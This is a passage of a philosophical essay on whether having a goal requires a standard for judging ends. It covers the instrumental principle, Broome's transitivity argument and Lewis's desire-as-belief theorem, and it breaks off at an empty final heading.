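Hampton's argument works against anyone who rejects moral norms just because they are mysterious. But it does not show that an instrumental norm requires a standard for ends, because someone could accept one mysterious norm and think that one is enough. She reaches that further conclusion by building a standard for ends into the norm. On her interpretation, an instrumentally rational person wills the end they judge best, where willing an end means sustaining a commitment to it through action. If Howard admits that a long life is the best end open to him, he goes wrong by wanting it without willing it. Finlay objects that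 this distorts the ordinary idea of the instrumental principle, which is supposed to guide people who already have an end. A Humean can therefore accept the ordinary principle without accepting Hampton's version.

### Two scopes

Philosophers distinguish two readings of the instrumental principle by what the word "ought" governs. Let E be an end and M a means:

- *Narrow scope*: if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then you ought to intend M.
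- *Wide scope*: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

If O stands for "you ought to make it the case that", I for "you intend" and B for "you believe that M is necessary for E", the difference is in the position of O:

- *Narrow scope*: (I(E) and B) → O(I(M))
- *Wide scope*: O((I(E) and B) → I(M))

Finlay gives an example that makes the narrow version hard to accept. A man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and discovers that he can get one only by stealing it. The narrow version implies that he ought to intend to steal it. The wide version implies only that he ought not to go on intending to give her the ring while believing that he must steal it and not intending to steal it. He can comply by choosing another present.

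Wallace takes the wide version from John Broome, who compares it to a requirement of logic. If someone believes *p* and believes that *p* implies *q*, it doesn't follow that she ought to believe *q*. Her belief in *p* may be badly supported, in which case she would do better to give up that belief.

Suppose Howard intends to live long and believes that he must have the injections. On the narrow version, he ought to intend to have them. This sounds right, but probably because a long life seems worth a few injections. If he were equally determined to win a trivial bet and needed the same painful injections to win it, it would seem much less obvious that he ought to intend to have them. The narrow version is therefore plausible mainly for ends that are worth the means they require, which gives Korsgaard some support.

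On the wide version, Howard violates a requirement if he keeps his intention and his belief but doesn't intend to have the injections. He could satisfy the requirement by having them or by giving up on a long life, whether or not a long life is worth having. Many people will think that giving up would be a serious mistake, but it would be a failure of prudence, which a Humean never expected the instrumental principle to rule out.

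The wide version does not fully answer Korsgaard. Howard violates it only if he still intends to live long while refusing the injections, and Korsgaard's argument is partly about how he could still intend that. Her opponents need to explain what it is to be committed to an end without mentioning reasons to pursue it.

### Committed to an end without thinking it good

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* proposes that a decision to pursue a goal is enough to explain why someone ought to take the means to it. Suppose someone is determined to lose 20 pounds and concludes that he can do so only by giving up chocolate. As long as he keeps this goal, he has to be willing to give up chocolate, but he also has a strong urge to eat some. Because of this resistance, he experiences what he has to do as something he *ought* to do. The "ought" disappears if he abandons the diet.

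On this account, his reason for the decision can be "subjective", in that he may simply want to lose weight more than he wants something else. He may even know that he ought not to pursue the end. But the essay also holds that anyone who decides on an end regards pursuing it as better, by some criterion, than not pursuing it. If "better" means more than "preferred", this reply rejects Korsgaard's conclusion but accepts something close to step 1.

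Wallace makes no such concession. He imagines himself, in a spiteful mood, resolving to burn all his roommate's books without believing that this is good or justified in any way. He is still committed to a goal he could fail to reach, for example by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen. His goal therefore sets a standard of success for his actions, even though he doesn't think it is worth anything.

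Korsgaard thinks people who stick to an end despite distraction and weakness must have something better to tell themselves than that they wanted it yesterday. Wallace answers that the book-burner can tell himself that he has *resolved* to burn the books. His resolution doesn't justify burning them, but it may be enough to keep him going.

Wallace uses "cleverness" for skill in pursuing ends that one thinks bad. For example, someone decides at midnight, against her better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum. After finding one shop closed and another sold out, she tracks down the only shop in town that still has it. If she had stayed determined to buy rum but not bothered to go there, she would have been irrational regardless of whether she ought to be drinking. The instrumental principle therefore seems to apply to ends that an agent doesn't endorse.

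Wallace admits that such commitments tend to be fragile. The book-burner will probably stop if he gets interested in a football game on television. People also can't plan far ahead around an end they think they ought not to pursue. Someone who believes he should work next Saturday can hardly rely on an intention to stay at home, because he will hope he doesn't carry it out. But this problem arises from his judgment that he ought to do something else. A grass counter who thinks counting is neither good nor bad has no such judgment, and could plan to count all summer.

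Wallace makes another concession that matters more for step 1. He thinks that when people act against their better judgment, their emotions usually make the action *seem* good to them, and he allows that choice may always presuppose some apparent value. Burning the books may seem good to the angry agent, although he doesn't believe that it is. Wallace's examples therefore count against the view that agents must judge their ends to be good, but not against the version of the guise of the good on which desires are appearances of goodness.

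If endorsing an end is not what makes people irrational when they neglect the means, something else must. Wallace traces the irrationality to a conflict among beliefs. He holds that nobody can intend to do something without believing that it is possible. Suppose Howard intends to live long, and knows that he can do so only if he intends to have the injections and that he doesn't intend to have them. He then has three beliefs that cannot all be true:

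1. It is possible that I will live long.
2. It is possible only if I intend to have the injections.
3. I do not intend to have the injections.

Howard can resolve the conflict by intending to have the injections or by ceasing to intend to live long, as the wide version requires. This explanation does not depend on whether a long life is good or whether he thinks it is.

One objection is that Howard could avoid the conflict by wrongly believing that he intends to have the injections. His beliefs would then be consistent, but he still wouldn't have taken the means. Wallace replies that people normally have ready access to their own intentions, so this false belief would itself be irrational. A more serious difficulty is that the second belief is often false. If Howard has until Friday to start the treatment, he can refuse it today and still think he may find the courage by then. His beliefs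 conflict only when he thinks he has had his last chance.

Broome explains the requirement without appealing to the agent's belief that success is possible. He thinks that to intend something is to be set to make it true, so anyone set to make one thing true must also be set to make true whatever it requires. Wallace objects that this covers side effects as well as means. If he has to drive to his morning class along a street littered with acorns, he must crush many of them, but he doesn't have to *intend* to. Broome distinguishes the two by adding that people are required to intend only what is necessary *as a means*, but he then has to explain what more there is to intending something than being set to make it true. Broome's explanation doesn't require the end to be good either.

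### Whether anyone can violate the principle

Korsgaard and Hampton argue that if there is a coherent instrumental norm, there must also be other norms of reason. Stephen Finlay, who defends Hume, agrees, but he denies that there are any other norms of reason and concludes that there is no instrumental norm.

Finlay argues for this with two tests. People must be able to violate a genuine norm of reason, and it must be reasonable to expect them to comply with it. A norm about desires fails the second test. Suppose a woman values world peace but believes the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to require her either to start killing or to stop valuing peace. A norm about intentions passes the second test, but Finlay thinks nobody can violate it.

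Finlay argues that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which already includes intending to take whatever means are necessary. It doesn't yet follow that someone intends the particular means she has identified. Suppose she wants to spot a kitten on the floor in the dark and believes that she must turn on the light. Turning on the light will also startle the fish, but she doesn't intend to startle them. Finlay thinks she does intend to turn on the light, because she believes that she can see the kitten only *by* doing so. As long as she believes this and intends to see the kitten, her efforts will be directed at getting the light on, and he thinks that is all it takes to intend it.

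Finlay therefore reinterprets the usual examples of instrumental irrationality. On his reading, a smoker who has resolved never to smoke again gives up that end when he lights a cigarette, even if he immediately adopts another by swearing that this will be the last. Korsgaard describes a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. Finlay says she is no longer resolved to ride by then. He could say the same of Howard, who may go on *wishing* for a long life after he has stopped intending to have one.

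This is plausible for the woman at the roller coaster, who has one chance and turns it down. It is less plausible for Howard if he keeps saving for old age and watching his diet while avoiding the clinic. Finlay can say that Howard expects to go next week, or has managed not to think about the injections. But if Howard insists that neither is true, the main reason to deny that he still intends to live long is Finlay's theory. Raz suggested that guilt and conflict can show that someone still has an end he isn't pursuing. Finlay reasonably answers that people also feel guilty about ends they only want or think they ought to have. Wallace thinks the principle is a real requirement, but he too finds deliberate violations of it hard to imagine. When people pass up a means they believe necessary, he says, we tend to question whether they are really committed to the end.

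Finlay also explains why people say "ought" about means if there is no instrumental norm. In his view, every "ought" is a recommendation relative to some end. Howard ought to have the injections relative to the end of living long, but not relative to the end of avoiding needles. Someone who tells him he ought to have them is normally telling him what a long life requires, not reporting a command of reason. This makes the instrumental "ought" little more than the goal's standard of success applied before the agent acts, whether or not the goal is worth pursuing.

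In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan proposes to do without instrumental rationality for a different reason. Sylvan argues that much of what philosophers describe as reasoning from ends to means is really reasoning about what it takes to respond to a value. When someone decides to knock before entering a friend's room, the knock is itself an act of respecting the friend's privacy, not a means of producing a situation where the friend has privacy. Sylvan would replace the order of means and ends with an order of values for whose sake people act.

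This proposal is closer to step 1 than Finlay's position is, because it gives an agent's values the role that her ends had before. But these are the values that her attitudes reflect, and Sylvan allows that the agent may be wrong to think in terms of them. The proposal also fits the knock better than it fits the injections, since Howard has no reason to want an injection except for what it will bring about.

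### Ends without requirements

Suppose Korsgaard is right that the instrumental principle binds only agents who see some reason to pursue their ends. The principle would then not bind an agent who saw no reason to pursue anything, but he might still have ends. A dog that opens a cupboard to get chocolate is taking means to an end. If it lay down beside the cupboard instead, still wanting the chocolate, few people would say it had violated a requirement of reason.

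To get from Korsgaard's conclusion to step 1, a defender has to add that only agents who are subject to the instrumental principle have purposes. One argument for this is that an end must make it possible for an agent to go wrong, since otherwise it would be no different from a tendency. But an agent can go wrong by failing to reach his goal without being irrational. A grass counter who miscounts has failed, even if he brought his notebook and counted as carefully as anyone could. Korsgaard later gives another argument, deriving requirements of this kind from what it takes to be an agent.

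Her 1997 argument may still explain why people need a standard for their ends when the means require a large sacrifice. Suppose the grass counter learns that he can go on counting only if he sells his house. The wide version of the instrumental principle permits him either to sell the house or to stop counting, but it doesn't help him choose. If he also wants to leave the house to his daughter, he can consider which he cares about more. If he cares about nothing except counting, he will presumably sell, and he can do so without asking whether counting is worth a house.

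## Whether consistent preferences need a standard for what may be preferred

A man who cares only about counting grass can sell his house to keep counting without violating the instrumental principle. Decision theory extends to people who have many ends and don't know which means will work, but it too seems to test goals only against one another. This suits Humeans, since Hume wrote that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without offending against reason. A decision theorist who agrees will ask only whether that person's preferences are consistent. The philosopher John Broome argues that nobody can test preferences for consistency without also judging which of them are reasonable. The philosopher David Lewis used decision theory against opponents of the Humean view, to argue that wanting something can't just be believing it to be good.

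### How decision theory describes goals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015), to *prefer* one option to another is to take it to be more desirable. A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the option will lead to it. Suppose the grass counter values finishing a large lawn at 10 and a small one at 4. Rain would stop him from finishing the large lawn, but trees shelter the small one. If his credence in rain is 0.5, the large lawn has an expected value of 5 and he should choose it. If his credence in rain rises to 0.7, the large lawn's expected value falls to 3 and he should choose the small one.

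These values come from the agent's own preferences. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, we can set Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. We then look for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she finds as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a value of 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, one of which is transitivity. But a scale built this way can't show that she is wrong to prefer Cardiff, and it could equally well represent a preference for the destruction of the world.

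Most philosophers in the field think of a preference as a judgment about what is desirable according to the agent. One could instead take decision theory to be about which outcomes really are better, which would give preferences a standard to meet. According to a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, José Luis Bermúdez thinks the theory could then no longer guide action, because people can't use the betterness relation in practical reasoning.

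The usual defence of transitivity does not require a standard for what may be preferred. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she has A, she should be willing to pay a little to swap it for C, then to swap C for B, and then B for A. She ends up with A again and less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. She is worse off in her own view, whatever A, B and C are.

### Maurice's holidays

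In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that this picture is incomplete. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity requires him to prefer home to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to home:

home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out how Maurice can defend himself. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but there is nothing cowardly about staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. He therefore says that he has four outcomes to rank and not three:

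home after refusing Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after refusing the mountains

No outcome now appears twice, so the cycle has disappeared.

Redescriptions like this are often right. In Amartya Sen's example, a friend offers you a choice of two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But if the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. Few people would call you irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving your friend an orange isn't the same as taking it and leaving her the small apple.

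The redescription also keeps the money pump from showing that Maurice is inconsistent. Someone could still take his money by offering him Rome, then home, then the mountains. But the offer of the mountains changes what he already has, because staying at home would now mean staying out of cowardice. He pays to avoid a loss that the offer created, and a perfectly consistent person might do the same.

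But anyone can use this defence, however erratic their choices. Given any three options and a choice between each pair, we can describe each outcome so that it includes the option the person turned down. Home becomes either home-instead-of-Rome or home-instead-of-mountaineering, and the other two options divide in the same way, which makes six outcomes. Maurice's three choices are now between three separate pairs. Transitivity can rule out a set of preferences only if some outcome appears in more than one of them, and here none does. So if every difference between outcomes counts, transitivity forbids no pattern of choices.

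Broome thinks rationality must limit which differences between outcomes count, and he offers two ways to do this. One is to treat outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If Maurice's worry about cowardice doesn't make such a preference rational, staying home is the same outcome whichever trip he refused, and his preferences are cyclical. The other is to let people distinguish as many outcomes as they like, but to require indifference between any two unless some difference makes a preference rational. Maurice may break this requirement, because he ranks staying home after refusing Rome above staying home after refusing the mountains.

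We have to know which preferences are rational before transitivity can rule any out. A moderate Humean accepts any preferences as long as they are consistent, so she can't say beforehand which ones are rational. Broome concludes that she must either accept any pattern of preferences among the options people could face, or stop being a Humean.

If Broome is right, preferences must answer to a standard independent of the agent's having them, much as step 4 claims goals must. But this standard may require very little. It might require the grass counter to be indifferent between two lawns that differ only in the day they were last mowed, without implying anything about whether counting grass is worthwhile. An agent can also have a purpose without meeting the standard. When Maurice packs for Rome, he is acting in order to get there, even if his preferences are circular. Broome's argument is about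 when preferences are rational, so a defender of step 4 would have to add that only agents with rational preferences have purposes.

### Whose differences count?

James Dreier, who is sympathetic to the Humean view, replies in *Rational preference* (1996) that Maurice's own attitudes can determine which differences count. If Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares how these two options are related, he is consistent. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences, even though Dreier takes no view on whether people should care about cowardice.

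Broome's conclusion partly anticipates this reply. He writes only that rationality would not constrain *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between options that a person could have to choose between. Maurice can't choose between staying home after refusing Rome and staying home after refusing the mountains, because what he has refused depends on what someone has offered him. For any set of choices, we can imagine impractical preferences of this kind that would make it consistent, so no choices are irrational in themselves.

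This is a problem for Humeans, but probably one they can accept. Maurice's consistency would depend on what he cares about as well as what he chooses, and there can be evidence of the former. For example, he might be relieved when a friend's climbing trip falls through before the friend can invite him. He might even avoid the friend that week, although doing so may be cowardly too.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. He takes the test to be whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, having refused Rome, to going mountaineering. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but in Rome she gets homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, but nothing in her story suggests that she would pass the test, because she distinguishes between two ways of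 being in Rome, not two ways of staying at home. Mamou considers extending the test to every comparison of this kind, but thinks it would be too much to expect people to check them all. However, Mauricette doesn't have to check anything. It is enough that she does mind being in Rome more when she could have stayed at home, just as someone's beliefs can be consistent even if she has never compared them.

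Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory applies only once someone has described the options, and that the description must already include everything the agent cares about. He thinks a separate theory should determine whether Maurice faces three outcomes or four. But he admits that an argument against Humeans might succeed within that theory. This concedes a lot, because Broome's original question was what belongs in the description. If the answer is "whatever the agent cares about", the defence is much the same as Dreier's. Philip Pettit gives a related answer, that people care about outcomes because of their properties and that we need everyday psychology to say which outcomes are the same.

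An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Mamou discusses, is a useful test of this answer. They asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, most people rejected the certain death of 400 in favour of a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. These preferences are inconsistent only if saving 200 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome. A Humean can say they are the same for almost everyone, since few people would claim to care about the wording after comparing the two descriptions.

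But someone might insist that he does care about the wording. Dreier would apparently have to call him consistent, whereas Broome could say that a difference in wording doesn't make a preference rational. Broome's verdict is more natural, but anyone who can accept Hume's remark about the scratched finger can probably accept Dreier's too.

### Utility functions that fit anything

A similar problem arises if we use utility functions, which assign values to outcomes, to determine which things have goals. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the history of what the thing actually did and 0 to every other possible history. The marble that rolls to the bottom of the bowl maximises one such function, and a marble glued to the rim maximises another.

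Like Maurice's redescription, this construction works by including what the agent does in the description of the outcome. But it causes a worse problem, because it removes the success standard. If the grass counter writes down 40,209 for a lawn with 40,212 blades, some utility function ranks 40,209 as the best number to write. A goal has to be something he could fail to reach, so a function we fit to his behaviour afterwards can't give him one.

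We can avoid this by restricting what the function may depend on. Suppose it may depend on whether the count is accurate but not on the exact movements of the pencil. Then we learn something when we find that the man maximises it, and we can predict that he will start again if he loses his place. The restriction is reasonable because an inaccurate count would bother him and a different pencil would not. Nothing bothers the marble, so we have no such basis for choosing among the countless functions that fit it. To justify the restriction in the grass counter's case, we needed to know what he cares about, but not whether he is right to care about it. So we didn't need a standard of value there, though someone who accepts step 4 might hope that only such a standard could justify the restriction.

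### Lewis's theorem

Lewis imagines a member of a hiring committee who would love to have Neiss as a colleague and wants nothing to do with Meane. She votes for Meane anyway, because she believes it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. Her belief about what is good seems to move her against her desires. An opponent of Hume might explain this by saying that some or all desires are beliefs about what is good. Lewis calls a precise version of this idea the *desire-as-belief thesis*, according to which a rational person wants something exactly to the degree that she believes it would be good.

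Let V(A) be the value that a person gives to A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C be her credence. Lewis writes Å, pronounced "A-halo", for the proposition that A is good. The thesis is then:

V(A) = C(Å)

If this were true, it would strongly support step 2. Beliefs can be false, so anyone who wanted something could be mistaken about whether it was good. But Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that the thesis conflicts with decision theory, and he gave a simpler argument in a sequel in 1996. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out the reasoning much as follows:

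1. The equation must hold whatever a rational person's credences are, so it must still hold after she learns something.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change V(A).
3. When she learns that A is true, her credence in Å becomes C(Å|A), which is the credence that she previously had in Å on the supposition that A is true.
4. So C(Å) must equal C(Å|A), whatever her credences are.
5. But for many credences, they are not equal.

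Step 2 holds even though people often lose interest in things once they have them, because V(A) measures how desirable A is to someone, not how strongly she longs for it. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis uses, V(A) is the average value of the different ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. The grass counter may finish a lawn in sunshine or in drizzle. Learning that he will finish doesn't change how likely sunshine is *if* he finishes, so the average stays the same.

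Let A be the proposition that he will finish the lawn, and Å the proposition that finishing it would be good. Suppose he has a credence of 1/2 in each and regards them as independent, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. A friend who knows the truth about both tells him only that at least one is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.

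| | At first | After learning "A or Å" | After also learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| He finishes, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| He finishes, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| He doesn't finish, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| He doesn't finish, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **C(Å)** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

After the friend's remark, his credence that finishing would be good is 2/3, so by the thesis V(A) is 2/3. If he then learns that he will finish, his credence that finishing is good drops to 1/2, so V(A) must too. But by step 2, this news can't change V(A). So he can't satisfy both the thesis and Jeffrey's theory.

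Making the thesis less exact doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap between C(Å) and C(Å|A) can be very large, so Lewis's argument also works against the claim that desires are nearly equal or proportional to beliefs about the good.

### Ways to escape

Huw Price proposes a minimal change to the equation. On his view, a person wants A to the degree that she believes A is good *on the supposition that A is true*, so V(A) = C(Å|A). In the grass counter's case, C(Å|A) is 1/2 at every stage, so the contradiction does not arise.

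However, a Humean might accept this equation for some people. Suppose that someone values every good possible world at 1 and every other world at 0, and that Å is true in exactly the good A-worlds. Jeffrey's formula then implies that V(A) = C(Å|A). A Humean can describe this person as having a basic desire for whatever is good, together with beliefs about what that is. To disagree with Hume, a defender of Price must add that every rational person has this desire. Lewis granted that a view on which people necessarily have certain desires would be anti-Humean, but he didn't think it was the right kind.

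Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an opponent of Hume could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about, not by what it would be evidence for. Suppose the grass counter doesn't know how large a lawn is, and would value finishing it more if it were large. The news that he will finish would be evidence that the lawn is small, although finishing it won't make it small. A causal theorist works out the value of finishing from his present credences about the lawn's size, so the news can lower that value, and step 2 fails.

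Lewis was a causal decision theorist. But as Hájek and Pettit explain, he used causal theory to determine what people should choose, and thought Jeffrey's theory was adequate for measuring how desirable a state of affairs is. For example, winning a million dollars is highly desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about. Philosophers also disagree about whether a causal version of the thesis avoids the contradiction.

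Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the result applies only to extremely idealised agents. Few people do have an exact credence that finishing a lawn would be good. But the thesis was about rational people, and it would be odd if someone could satisfy it only by being less than fully rational.

Hájek and Pettit notice that Lewis keeps Å fixed while the person's credences change. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", then "finishing is good" may express a different proposition when the grass counter's state of mind changes. His credence in the new proposition could then match V(A), even though his credence in the old one doesn't. Lewis had considered this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any value that someone gives to A, she will have the same credence in some proposition, but that is no reason to think it is the proposition that A is *objectively* good.

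Lewis's complaint matters for the argument about purposes because, if "good" only means "I approve of it", the grass counter could be wrong to call his goal good only if he were wrong about his own attitudes. His goal would answer to little more than it did under Hobbes's definition. But Hájek and Pettit also discuss theories in which less depends on the agent. A consequentialist could say that goodness is the same for everyone, and that the right action for a person is the one that, as far as she can tell, produces the most of it. What is right then varies with her credences, but she can't make an action right just by approving of it.

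Bradley and List object to the kind of information the grass counter learns from his friend. They treat each possible world as a pair of states, one containing all the non-evaluative facts and the other all the facts about value. If a person's credence in each world is the product of her credences in these two states, learning a non-evaluative fact, such as that it rained last night, does not change her beliefs about what is good. As long as she learns only facts of this kind, C(Å) and C(Å|A) stay equal and the thesis holds. The friend's remark is different because it connects a fact about what will happen with a fact about what is good.

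But people often treat ordinary facts as evidence about value. If the grass counter hears that everyone he admires has given up counting grass, he may begin to doubt that it is worthwhile. Bradley and List answer that when facts and values are connected in someone's mind, we should no longer expect V(A) to stay the same after she learns A. Their example is a decathlete who is bad at sprinting and good at the high jump, and so prefers worlds in which athletic merit depends more on jumping. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, she may prefer worlds in which merit depends more on sprinting. Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, also questions the assumption that V(A) stays the same after someone learns A.

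Lewis's reason for step 2 was that a complete description of a world already includes what is good in it, so our opinions about what is good can't affect the value we give that world. The decathlete example doesn't clearly refute this. It shows which standard of athletic merit she would like to be true, but a world isn't obviously better because its standards favor her. The escape works best where fact and value are not connected, and there Bradley and List don't have to reject step 2.

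Most critics have accepted Lewis's argument and tried to limit what follows from it. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues instead that the argument is unsound because it relies on an assumption that Lewis's own principles can be used to disprove.

### Answering to the good without believing in it

Another, simpler reason to doubt the desire-as-belief thesis is that how much someone wants a thing can depend on how good it would be as well as how likely it is to be good. Someone who is ill may be certain that a biscuit would be good and only half certain that a new drug would be, and still want the drug much more. Broome allows for this in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), where he argues that a rational person wants things to the degree of their *expected goodness*. If the biscuit has a goodness of 1 and the cure has a goodness of 100, the drug's expected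 goodness is 50, and it is rational for her to want it fifty times as much as the biscuit.

Broome argues that this principle is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson also defend it, and argue that their defence vindicates a version of the desire-as-belief thesis that allows for many levels of goodness. So Lewis hasn't shown that the strength of a rational person's desires can't depend on her beliefs about value. But the principle doesn't by itself give goals an independent standard, because a Humean could accept it and add that how good something is for a person depends on what she wants.

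Lewis's theorem also doesn't affect the view that desires answer to the good without being beliefs about it. Fear may answer to danger in the same way. Many people who are terrified of house spiders are certain that the spiders are harmless. Their fear is mistaken because there is no danger, although its strength doesn't match their credence that there is. If a dog's desire for chocolate is mistaken in the same way, the dog need not have any credence that chocolate is good. The correctness reading is therefore compatible with the theorem, and so is the claim that desires are appearances of the good. Hitting his opponent can look very good to the squash player even when his credence that it would be good is close to zero.

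Lewis's Humean view is compatible with much of this. As *Doing What Is Best* notes, he thinks we may use "desire" for any state that moves us to act. He would therefore say that the committee member who votes for Meane has a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, even though she feels no enthusiasm. Someone who accepts step 1 can agree, and add that having this cold desire is a way of treating Meane's appointment as worth bringing about.

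## How independent the standard must be, and where the demand for one stops

If the committee member treats Meane's appointment as worth bringing about, step 2 implies that she applies a standard the appointment could fail to meet. Step 3 adds that the appointment can't meet this standard just because it is her goal. Step 5 places the standard entirely outside her. How independent of her the standard must be depends on why step 3 is true.

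### When whatever seems right is right

The best-known argument of this form is about words. In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar whenever it occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in other words, so he can only concentrate on the sensation and try to fix the connection in his memory. Wittgenstein objects that the diarist then has no criterion of correctness. He would like to say that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", but that only means that there is no "right" here. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* traces the objection to the premise that meaning is normative. "Table" is a word rather than a squiggle because it has correct and incorrect uses.

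The argument for step 3 has the same form. If a goal passed a test just because the agent had it, none of the agent's goals could fail it.

The parallel is not exact, because the diarist's trouble is in *applying* a sign, which corresponds to acting on a goal. The grass counter's goal already distinguishes what seems right from what is right, since 40,209 seems right to him and is wrong. He would be more like the diarist if he walked round a lawn until it seemed to him that he had finished, and nothing else counted as finishing. He would then have no success standard, and it is doubtful that he would have a goal. Wittgenstein's argument therefore gives some support to the claim that a goal must set a success standard, but both sides already accept that claim.

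Choosing a goal is like choosing what a word will mean. Someone who invents a word can misuse it later, but he didn't have to get anything right when he chose its meaning. If goals are similar, a person can be right or wrong in how he pursues a goal without having been right or wrong to adopt it, which strongly favors the Humean view.

Step 3 holds without the comparison, because it is only a claim about what a standard for the goal would have to be like if there were one. It also assumes less than Wittgenstein's argument does on its most popular reading. *Five Private Language Arguments* (2007) rejects that reading for relying on the principle that nobody can follow a rule without a usable criterion for applying it correctly. Step 3 doesn't require a usable criterion. The grass counter's goal could fail a test he can't carry out, as long as his having the goal doesn't determine the result.

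Many standards meet this condition. They differ in how much they are independent of:

| The standard is independent of | Example | How counting grass could fail |
|---|---|---|
| This goal | The agent's other values | He neglects his daughter, whom he values more |
| All the agent's attitudes | The good of his kind | It leaves him without friends, whom human beings need whatever he thinks |
| Any particular agent | A shared practice | Other grass counters agree that his kind of lawn isn't worth counting |
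| All agents | Plato's Form of the Good | It is worthless even if every agent approves of it |

### The agent's other values

Gary Watson, who described the squash player, distinguishes a person's motivational system from her valuational system in *Free Agency* (1975). The motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do, all things considered. The squash player's urge to hit his opponent belongs only to his motivational system.

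Suppose the grass counter has a daughter and realises that he has missed her birthday to count grass. He may judge that the afternoon wasn't worth it, although he still wants to finish counting. His goal has failed a standard that comes from his own values but not from the goal itself, and Step 3 permits such a standard.

Someone who wants a more independent standard could try to repeat step 3 for the man's values as a whole, arguing that if nothing outside them can test them, whatever values he has will pass. That is true, but his values as a whole are not one of his goals. A teacher who checks each of a pupil's answers against the others is still testing them, even though a consistently mistaken pupil would get full marks. Demanding more would require the further premise that a person must treat his whole set of values as worth having, which steps 1 to 3 don't imply.

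The original grass counter is a harder case, because he cares only about counting and has no other values to test it by. If only other values could supply the standard, steps 1 to 4 would imply that he has no purpose. A defender can avoid this by finding him a more distant standard, and a Humean can avoid it by rejecting step 1 or step 2. Step 3 doesn't favour either response, because it supports at most the claim that the standard must be independent of this goal, and only if the goal needs a standard.

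### The good of a kind

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, like Boyle and Lavin, find a more distant standard in the kind of living thing an agent is. Moosavi explains in *Natural Goodness without Natural History* that, on their view, deep roots are good in an oak because of the kind of tree it is, whether or not they suit anyone else. The standard comes from statements like those in nature documentaries, such as "the bobcat has four legs". This statement would remain true even if most bobcats lost a leg in accidents, because it is not a statistic, and a three-legged bobcat would be defective.

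The statements must also fit together as means and ends. For example, the bobcat has sharp eyesight in order to hunt at dawn and dusk, and hunts then in order to stalk its prey with stealth. Moosavi argues that "in order to" can't just describe causes, because each stage in the life of a volcano causes the next, but no volcano is defective for failing to erupt. In a living thing, the stages also contribute to something good in its life. Like Bedau's account of the marble, this takes the notion of good for granted, but Foot and Thompson's followers don't claim to derive values from value-free facts.

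By this standard, the grass counter could be living badly whatever he thinks about it. Foot also applies the standard to morality, holding that justice and benevolence are good in human beings as deep roots are good in oaks. Justice is then one of the standards for a person's goals. However, an oak with shallow roots still has roots, and an unjust goal would still be a goal. Foot's followers could say that nothing would count as a root or a goal unless it belonged to some form of life with its own standards. That would support the correctness reading, but it is a substantial claim about life and doesn't follow from step 3.

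Moosavi objects that Foot and Thompson misjudge unusual individuals. On their account, an adjustment that helps an organism in its circumstances still counts against it if the adjustment is unusual for its species. She would instead rely on facts about how that individual would be under different conditions. Rawls's man, who by nature enjoys only counting grass, may be such an individual. He lives badly by the standard of what human beings characteristically do, but he might live even worse if he stopped counting. He could be wrong about how he would fare, so Moosavi's standard is also independent of his opinions, although it depends on what he in particular is like.

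### Shared practices and the Form of the Good

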